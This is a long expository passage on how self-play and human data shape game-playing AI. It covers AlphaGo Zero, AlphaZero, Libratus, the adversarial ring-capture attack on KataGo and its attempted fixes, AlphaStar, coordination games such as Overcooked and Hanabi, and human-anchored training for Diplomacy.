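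For a more controlled comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on games from KGS, an online Go server used mainly by amateurs. It learned to predict the players' moves and, with less weight, who won. This human-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, giving the highest probability to the move played in 54.3 percent of positions, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

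This is good evidence that copying a fixed set of human games is worse than continued self-play, at least in Go. It doesn't show that human games harm a program that goes on to self-play, as Master did. To test that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical programs by self-play, with the same features and training time, starting one from random parameters and the other from a network trained to imitate human games.

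Search matters as much as the choice of training data. AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it used search. The program can look ahead reliably because the rules of Go determine exactly what position each move produces. Few activities outside games can be simulated as accurately.

### Old knowledge found again

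After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours its games involved several battles at once.

Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that professionals have refined over centuries. AlphaGo Zero discovered common human joseki by itself. After ten hours of training, it preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals also play this sequence often. AlphaGo Zero later dropped this version for a variation that people had not known. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's joseki and use them in top competitions.

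Experts had long recommended some of the dropped sequences, so here self-play did correct human judgement. But the program also arrived at many of the same answers as human players without ever seeing a human game, which suggests that most of this traditional knowledge was sound. The larger network from the 40-day run agreed with professionals in 51.3 percent of positions, slightly more often than the three-day network.

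AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in its training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones while the other keeps extending them, and the chase zigzags across the board. Perhaps a person can follow the repeating pattern by eye, while a search has to work through it one move at a time. A self-taught program can be strong overall and still lack something a beginner knows. People have since beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting gaps of another kind.

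### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Go's rules suit the kind of network that AlphaGo used, so the method might not have worked as well for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its program, AlphaZero, trained from scratch for each game with almost identical settings. It no longer treated rotated or reflected boards as equivalent, which is correct in Go but not in chess, and it predicted draws as well as wins.

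AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each game, at one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | None | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Four hours sounds short, but 5,000 specialised chips were generating its practice games.

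Stockfish judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped to design, with carefully tuned weights, rather than by imitating human games. It searched 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000 and used its network to choose which ones. The result therefore supports Sutton's older argument, about knowledge that researchers program in by hand, more directly than it supports the one he made with Silver about ratings. The match compared hardware as well as methods, since AlphaZero ran on four of the specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 ordinary processor threads.

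In chess, as in Go, self-play produced many strategies that people already knew. Silver, Hubert and colleagues looked at the 12 most popular human chess openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played each frequently at some stage of its training.

### Libratus and the very large bet

Poker differs from Go and chess in that players cannot see each other's cards. Libratus, which played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used no neural network. It computed its basic strategy from the rules by playing against itself, gradually shifting each decision towards the choices that would have earned more.

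Libratus's most surprising habit was betting far more than the pot, as Noam Brown describes in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. With $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they feel adventurous, but Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes wondering whether the program had the best one or was bluffing. Strong players had a low opinion of such overbets because weak players go all in for no good reason.

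A simplified case explains why the same bet can be foolish from one player and excellent from another. Suppose the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent holds something in between. The pot is $P$, the bet is $B$, and a fraction $q$ of the bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins $P + B$ against a bluff and loses $B$ against a strong hand, so calling breaks even on average when

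$$q(P + B) = (1 - q)B, \quad\text{which gives}\quad q = \frac{B}{P + 2B}$$

With $100 in the pot, a $100 bet gives $q = 1/3$, or one bluff for every two strong hands. A $10,000 bet gives $q = 0.4975$, or almost one bluff for every strong hand. At these ratios, the bettor earns the value of the pot on average whether the opponent calls or folds. A bigger bet lets the bettor bluff with more worthless hands and still earn this average. But opponents will fold to someone who overbets only with strong hands, and will call someone who bluffs too often, taking $10,000 each time they catch a bluff.

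A coach who rated Libratus's bets one by one would have had trouble judging its overbets. The quality of an overbet depends on all the other hands with which the player would have made it, and a coach can't see those by looking at a single hand. Experts who marked overbets down because they associated them with weak players would have been right about nearly every person they had seen make one.

The professionals lost even though they had unusual help in working out Libratus's strategy. At the end of each day, Brown's team gave them a record of every hand it had held, whereas an ordinary opponent would have revealed perhaps a third. According to Brown, overbetting was one of the main things the professionals said they would do more of afterwards, and it has become much more popular in high-stakes games.

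### Whether people came to agree

For poker, the evidence that people changed their minds comes from the recollection of the man who led the program's development. Go has better evidence because professionals record their games. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, a total of 5.8 million moves. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated how much each move raised or lowered the chance of winning compared with its own best choice. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2016 and 2017.

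Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had recorded before. After 2016, these novel moves came earlier in the game than expected from the previous trend. They also improved by 1.11 points on the quality index, compared with 0.60 for familiar moves, after adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game. Novel moves had scored 0.61 points below familiar ones before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points below afterwards.

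Until 2016, it was usually sensible for a professional to distrust an unfamiliar move, because unfamiliar moves were worse on average.

Go players seem to have learned something more general from the programs than a list of moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point 99 percent of games have left all recorded sequences. Players also replied better when opponents departed from the program's recommendations. However, the moves were rated using KataGo, which players also study with, so some of the measured gain could come from learning to play the kinds of moves it rates highly.

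*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that helps show whether AI caused the change after 2016, which a before-and-after comparison cannot do by itself. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Bilalić and colleagues also cite research that found larger gains among younger players.

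*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas the experiments of the early 1930s had transformed opening play. Beheim concludes that self-taught programs and people largely converged on the same openings. At least for openings, this evidence does not support the claim by Ke Jie, the world's top player at the time, after he lost to AlphaGo Master in 2017, that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

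This fits with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Beheim focused on the first two moves, which define broad families of openings, while Shin and colleagues scored the individual decisions that follow. Professionals seem to have had the broad plan right but many details wrong, and in a game of perhaps 200 moves, small errors add up to a defeat. Human play had also been becoming more like the programs' play before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that over 300 years of games, human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise since 2017.

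Professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, accepts that the programs play better but dislikes their effect on Go. In Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), he says he learned Go as an art, and "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Winning more games would not address his objection, because the programs' reward did not include what he valued.

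### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go professionals mostly learned by studying programs' moves and working out the reasons for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people. Their candidate concepts were patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along worse lines it had considered. They kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

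Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-stage test. They first solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four improved, from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 25 to 47 percent correct. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

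In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero reached the same square by a route that seems to waste time. It first attacked with the bishop, provoking the opponent to advance a pawn, and then retreated. The advanced pawn weakens the opposing king, so several moves later White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original square. On another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea useful but "not natural".

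The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. They also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, which made success more likely. The results therefore show that the best players can pick up some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but not how much of its play would remain beyond them.

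## Weaknesses that self-play leaves undiscovered

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing only against themselves. But their training opponents played much as they did, and a program that beats every opponent it has faced can still lose to one that plays differently. In theory, self-play can prevent this in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but in practice it has not, even in Go.

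### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average result when that player uses strategy $x$ and the opponent uses strategy $y$. The opponent's average result is then $-u(x,y)$. A strategy can include chance, such as rolling a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors. For games with a finite number of possible strategies, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

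$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

The left side is the best average the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows the strategy and replies as well as possible. The middle is the lowest average the opponent can hold the first player to. Both equal $v$, the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy $x^*$ achieves the maximum on the left, so $u(x^*,y) \ge v$ for every opponent $y$.

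If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, this strategy wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws the rest. Go also has value 0 if each player plays Black and White equally often, so an equilibrium player would at least break even against anyone.

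The guarantee holds even against opponents the player has never met. A program that had reached equilibrium would not need people to look for its weaknesses, because no opponent could exploit them. Two-player zero-sum games are therefore the best case for removing people from training. The guarantee does not hold in games that have several equilibria and require players to coordinate.

How far a strategy falls short of the guarantee is its exploitability:

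$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. Playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

### Why training only approximates it

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version mostly plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Every version is as exploitable as the first, even though the training record looks like steady progress because each version beats its predecessor.

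A learner can escape the circle by playing the best reply to the average of all past play. It still plays long runs of one move, but the overall shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play like this one provably reach an equilibrium. They also cite an argument that circles matter less in real games as players get better, because a very strong Go player should beat nearly everyone a weaker player beats.

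The proofs assume that the learner can work out a good reply in every situation. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so a network has to generalise from the tiny fraction that come up in self-play. If a kind of position almost never arises, training hardly changes the network's evaluation of it. The opponent doesn't exploit the resulting mistakes, because it is a copy of the same program and misjudges the position in the same way.

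### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but had no access to its weights.

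The attacker started from random play, so it would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little. The researchers therefore first trained it against early versions of KataGo, moved to later versions as its win rate rose, and then gradually let KataGo search more deeply.

An early attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo used, it got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's doomed stones. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The team then blocked KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker.

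The new attacker was trained with 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3 percent of games against the original KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play far above human level. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as -1, KataGo's average result was $0.027 - 0.973 = -0.946$, so its exploitability was at least 0.946. By this worst-case measure, KataGo was almost as exploitable as someone who always plays rock, though the winning reply was much harder to find.

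More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern at a level of skill where it was expected to have faded.

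### The encircled group

The attacker wins by capturing a ring of stones. In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo treats the ring as safe, usually putting its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring.

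David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network may count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group has ends. In a ring, the totals can travel round and include the same liberties two or three times, so a group about to die looks healthy. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept their other tactical features, the misjudgement went away. He was more than 70 percent confident that this mechanism and the rarity of such rings in training broadly explained the misjudgement.

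Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

Without such a trick, even the best players need a handicap to beat KataGo. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, came back from a loss to win a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap. According to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

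Other self-taught programs have the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. People have since used the trick to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with such rings already on the board, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against a version of KataGo trained on these positions and using 4,096 simulations.

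Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two more. One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The other defence replaced the type of network. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program by self-play with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly and so need not pass liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour. They then trained new attackers against each program:

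| Defence | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers won by capturing rings that differed in shape or in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time. Another attacker won without a ring by exploiting the rule against repeating an earlier position. It got KataGo to give up two stones that KataGo then could not win back. This attacker won 91 percent of games against KataGo with 512 simulations, and its training took 6 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

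The arms race helps to show whether self-play falls short because the system never learns some positions or because it forgets what it has learned. With at least 16 simulations per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, partly because its training data still included games against them. It lost to new variations, which suggests that the problem was more a failure to learn some positions than forgetting. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted that KataGo would keep forgetting, learning to avoid rings in one corner while losing the ability to avoid them in another.

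The defences did make the program harder to attack. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 percent of games when the defended program used 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining weaknesses, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

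The vision transformer's losses show that Wu's account of neighbouring points cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They have not isolated its effect, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary games, and KataGo was already superhuman at those when the ring attack beat it.

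### Whether human examples would have closed the gap

Pelrine's victories are not strong evidence for keeping people in training, because a program found the weakness he exploited. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited it this way before their attacking program did.

Training on human games would probably not have helped much. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, and a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. The training data for a network that imitates professionals would therefore include very few examples. To test this directly, researchers could attack two programs that are identical except that one began with human games.

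A person correcting KataGo's moves during self-play would have had the same problem, since they might have watched a thousand games without seeing a dangerous ring. Once people see one, however, they can explain the danger to a beginner, who can then recognise it in other shapes. KataGo's training had no comparable step from an example to a general rule.

People can also help by choosing the positions a program practises from, without judging its moves. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an experiment with the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed, and earlier programs missed most of its key moves. KataGo trained on it for a week, starting about 70 percent of its self-play games from the problem. Most of those games began at random points in solutions that people had worked out or in some of KataGo's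 own lines. KataGo received only the positions, with no information about which moves people thought best.

By the end of the week, KataGo had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, including one of the strangest, which it rediscovered only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in human analysis. The best known human solution had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's new moves seemed to give White a win by one or two. The experiment had no comparison run without the human positions, so KataGo might have reached the same results without them. Even so, the experiment is a useful model for the dispute over human judgement, because people directed KataGo to a neglected part of the game without constraining its conclusions.

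### Strategies that self-play may never try

Self-play can also miss strategies that would make a program stronger, because it can reward only strategies that the program happens to try. Suppose a plan works only if a player makes ten particular choices in a row, and an untrained policy makes each with probability 0.1. It will complete the plan about once in ten billion attempts. If imitating people raises each probability to 0.5, the policy will complete the plan about once in a thousand attempts, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from.

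AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and armies while seeing only part of the map. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing other programs, and reached the game's top human league in 2019. In DeepMind's tests, versions trained without the human games were much weaker. The tests compared versions after limited training, so they show that human games made learning faster, but self-play alone might have reached the same level with more training.

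AlphaStar's developers also tried to stop it from cycling through the same strategies or keeping hidden weaknesses. They trained it in a league, a pool of past and present programs. The main agents learned to beat the whole pool. Some of the others, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, much as the attacker did with KataGo, and the main agents then had to play against them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a league might produce more robust Go programs but require more computing.

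OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, used no human games and practised against its current self and a selection of its past versions. To make up for the missing examples, its designers rewarded it frequently for progress during a game instead of waiting for the final result. Their ideas about what counts as progress therefore still influenced which strategies it tried. Jane Street suspects that both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five fell short of clearly superhuman play partly because they explored too little.

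In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested whether a program could master a strategy game without human games, past opponents, or rewards for anything but the final result. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18.

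The designers still had to solve exploration, because an untrained policy on a full-size map almost never captures the enemy general and so gets almost no useful signal. They first placed the two generals two to six squares apart, where random moves often succeed, and then widened the distance in five stages until it matched the real game. This made wins more frequent without specifying which moves were good.

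Straka and colleagues also measured how much rewards for intermediate progress would have helped. After 24 hours, programs trained with such rewards led programs rewarded only for winning by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70 percent of games against them. After 48 hours the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63 percent. The final program trained on roughly ten times as much play as those in the comparison. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to keep shrinking with more training, which would mean that the hand-designed rewards mainly save time.

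The version they put on the ladder used an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. From 4,000 rounds onward, this average beat the latest version at every point they checked. They suggest that the average retains the ability to play against opponents that the latest version no longer faces. Averaging parameters differs from averaging past play in rock-paper-scissors, so it lacks that method's guarantee, but it may reduce the same kind of forgetting.

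Stratego is a harder test of whether simple self-play can handle hidden information, because players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces and the game has about $10^{175}$ times as many possible lines of play as Go. Straka and colleagues report that a team led by Samuel Sokota reached superhuman play in 2026 with a single learner and no league. The training method rewards the policy for varied choices and penalises large changes from one version to the next. In rock-paper-scissors, these make the policy spiral in towards an even mixture of the three moves instead of jumping from one to the next.

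The Generals.io results come from games against people and ordinary bots, so they are weak evidence of what a trained attacker would find. Players on the ladder had two months to look for a weakness in an opponent that never changed, but none found a reliable counter-strategy, and even the strongest lost most of their games. KataGo also had an excellent record against people and ordinary bots before researchers trained a program to beat it, and its weakness went unexploited for about three years of public use.

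## Driving, Diplomacy and other tasks that depend on human conventions

The guarantee for an equilibrium player in Go or poker covers only two-player zero-sum games. Driving is not zero-sum, because drivers do well or badly together. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road, and each driver scores 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Keeping right is a convention, which means it is one of several equally good options and works only if others follow it too.

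Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, since neither driver gains by switching alone. Self-play can settle on either, because the reward doesn't favour one over the other. A program that settles on the left always scores 1 with its copies, so its training scores don't reveal that it would score 0 among people who keep right. More training with its copies would not help, because it already gets the highest possible score with them. Choosing a side at random with equal probability guarantees an average of 0.5 with any partner, and no other strategy guarantees more.

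Human examples can settle the choice. A human anchor is a policy that imitates human examples, and a penalty pulls the self-play policy towards it during training. The usual penalty measures how far apart the two policies' probabilities are:

$$D(\text{anchor} \,\|\, \text{policy}) = \sum_a \text{anchor}(a)\,\ln\frac{\text{anchor}(a)}{\text{policy}(a)}$$

Suppose the anchor keeps right 90 percent of the time. If the policy does the same, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the penalty is 0. If the policy keeps left 90 percent of the time, the penalty is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\frac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76.

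Training now maximises the score minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where $\lambda$ is a weight chosen by the designers. An untrained program picks each side half the time, so neither side scores better at first, and even a small penalty can tip the program to the right. Once it picks right more often, so do its copies, and keeping right then scores better too. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program ends up keeping right more than 99 percent of the time. The anchor therefore determines which convention the program learns, while training on the score removes most of the anchor's mistakes.

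### Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering dishes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that programs trained by self-play scored much lower with people than with their own copies. A program trained this way learns to rely on a partner who moves exactly as it would, but people move differently. Programs that had practised with a model imitating people did better with real people.

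In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. A group can agree that a hint about colour also means "play your newest card", but a stranger will not know this. Self-play programs perform poorly with people in Hanabi too, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

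*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tries to solve this problem without human data. In the simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 when paired with a copy of itself. Two programs trained separately usually settle on different levers, so they earn only about 0.11 on average. Other-Play randomly relabels interchangeable options for one partner during training. The program can no longer rely on an arbitrary choice among the nine, so it learns to pick the tenth and earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. In Hanabi, the method improved scores with separately trained programs and with people.

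Relabelling works only if some option stands out. The two drivers have no equivalent of the tenth lever, because left and right are interchangeable, so they would average 0.5 with Other-Play. A newcomer can learn which side people drive on only from people, or from something people made, such as a map or a road sign.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They used self-play from different random starts to train a varied set of partners for the cooking game Overcooked, and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new program to work with all of them. It scored higher with people than either an ordinary self-play program or one trained with a model of human players. This is good evidence that some failures with people come from training with too narrow a range of partners. A program trained with many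 kinds of partner can adapt to a new one if it has enough time during the game to detect what that partner is doing.

In late 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that methods of this kind had worked in simplified settings but had not yet matched human performance in large collaborative ones. They tested their own method on Diplomacy, a much larger setting than a kitchen with two cooks.

### Diplomacy from scratch

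In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can attack, hold or support another unit, including another player's. Support counts only if it matches what the other unit does, so two players who want to help each other can still fail by choosing different plans. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to infer one another's intentions from the orders.

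Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. The first obstacle was the number of possible actions, often more than $10^{20}$ per turn. In one position, France is doing well unless Austria plays one of only two combinations of orders, and a random choice would produce one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes orders that already look good, changes those of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the change if it improves the expected result.

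This was enough for a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who were allowed as many practice games as they liked, and averaged 78 percent of the points after an adjustment for luck. That version is zero-sum with two players, so human conventions don't matter. (DORA still had weaknesses of the kind found in KataGo, and a program trained to exploit it won about 90 percent of the time.)

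In seven-player Diplomacy, a program's results depended on which programs it played against. The researchers tested one copy of a program against six copies of another, so a program as good as its opponents would average a score of 1/7, or 14.3 percent. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games. The "human-started" program began with networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play. During that training, it still used the original human-trained network to suggest moves.

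| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when playing alone against six copies of the other. If DORA had simply been a weak player, SearchBot would have done well. Two DORA runs also could not work with each other, even though they used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, which is the clearest evidence that the programs had learned incompatible habits. DORA's trouble with human-like players therefore needn't mean that people play Diplomacy badly, because DORA had learned one of many workable sets of habits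 and people use a different one.

### Diplodocus and the human anchor

During self-play, the 2022 program, Diplodocus, rewards each player for a high score but adds a penalty for straying from a policy that imitates people. It models the other players with a range of penalty weights, to allow for differences in how closely they follow human habits. For its own moves it uses a very low weight, so it searches for a strong reply to players who behave more or less like people.

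The Diplomacy version of the penalty reverses the order of the two policies, giving $D(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{anchor})$. In the driving example, the penalty for a policy that keeps left 90 percent of the time is still 1.76. The two versions differ for a policy that always keeps right. Its penalty is only 0.11 under the Diplomacy version but infinite under the other, which requires a policy to keep some chance of doing everything the anchor does.

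Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether the anchor mattered by comparing programs with the same type of network in games against a mixed set of opponents. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent, against 13 percent for a retrained DORA. A program that started from human imitation and then used ordinary self-play scored 15 percent. It had drifted away from human play during training and so became worse at predicting human moves. In this case, the program had to keep returning to human games throughout training, not just start from them.

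The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the version of Diplodocus that stayed closer to human play ranked first, with an average score of 27 percent. The freer version ranked third, with 26 percent, and DORA ranked 32nd, with 13 percent. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is large.

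Three experts also reviewed anonymised games. They agreed that DORA was weak, mostly because it picked fights with too many neighbours and misjudged how people would respond. One noted that DORA did not seem to account for "vindictiveness", people's willingness to retaliate even when it hurts them. They disagreed about the freer version of Diplodocus, whose play one expert called "exceptional" and another "very weak". They had reviewed different games, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, if the more critical expert's verdicts had served as the reward, training would have moved away from a policy that finished third in the tournament.

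### Strategies that experienced players avoid

Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra admired Diplodocus's fleet-based Germany but would not fully adopt it. He describes other surprises in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Players usually defend their home centres because they can build new units only there. Playing England, Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland and pushed into areas that were easier to hold. It later recaptured its home and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra now heads for such safe areas himself when under attack, and has found this generally quite effective.

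He is more cautious about committing everything to one ally at the start. "It's an approach humans get trained out of", he says, because experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly. He says Diplodocus's risky German opening worked because most people playing France thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them, and so did not attack. The strategy might stop working if people changed that habit.

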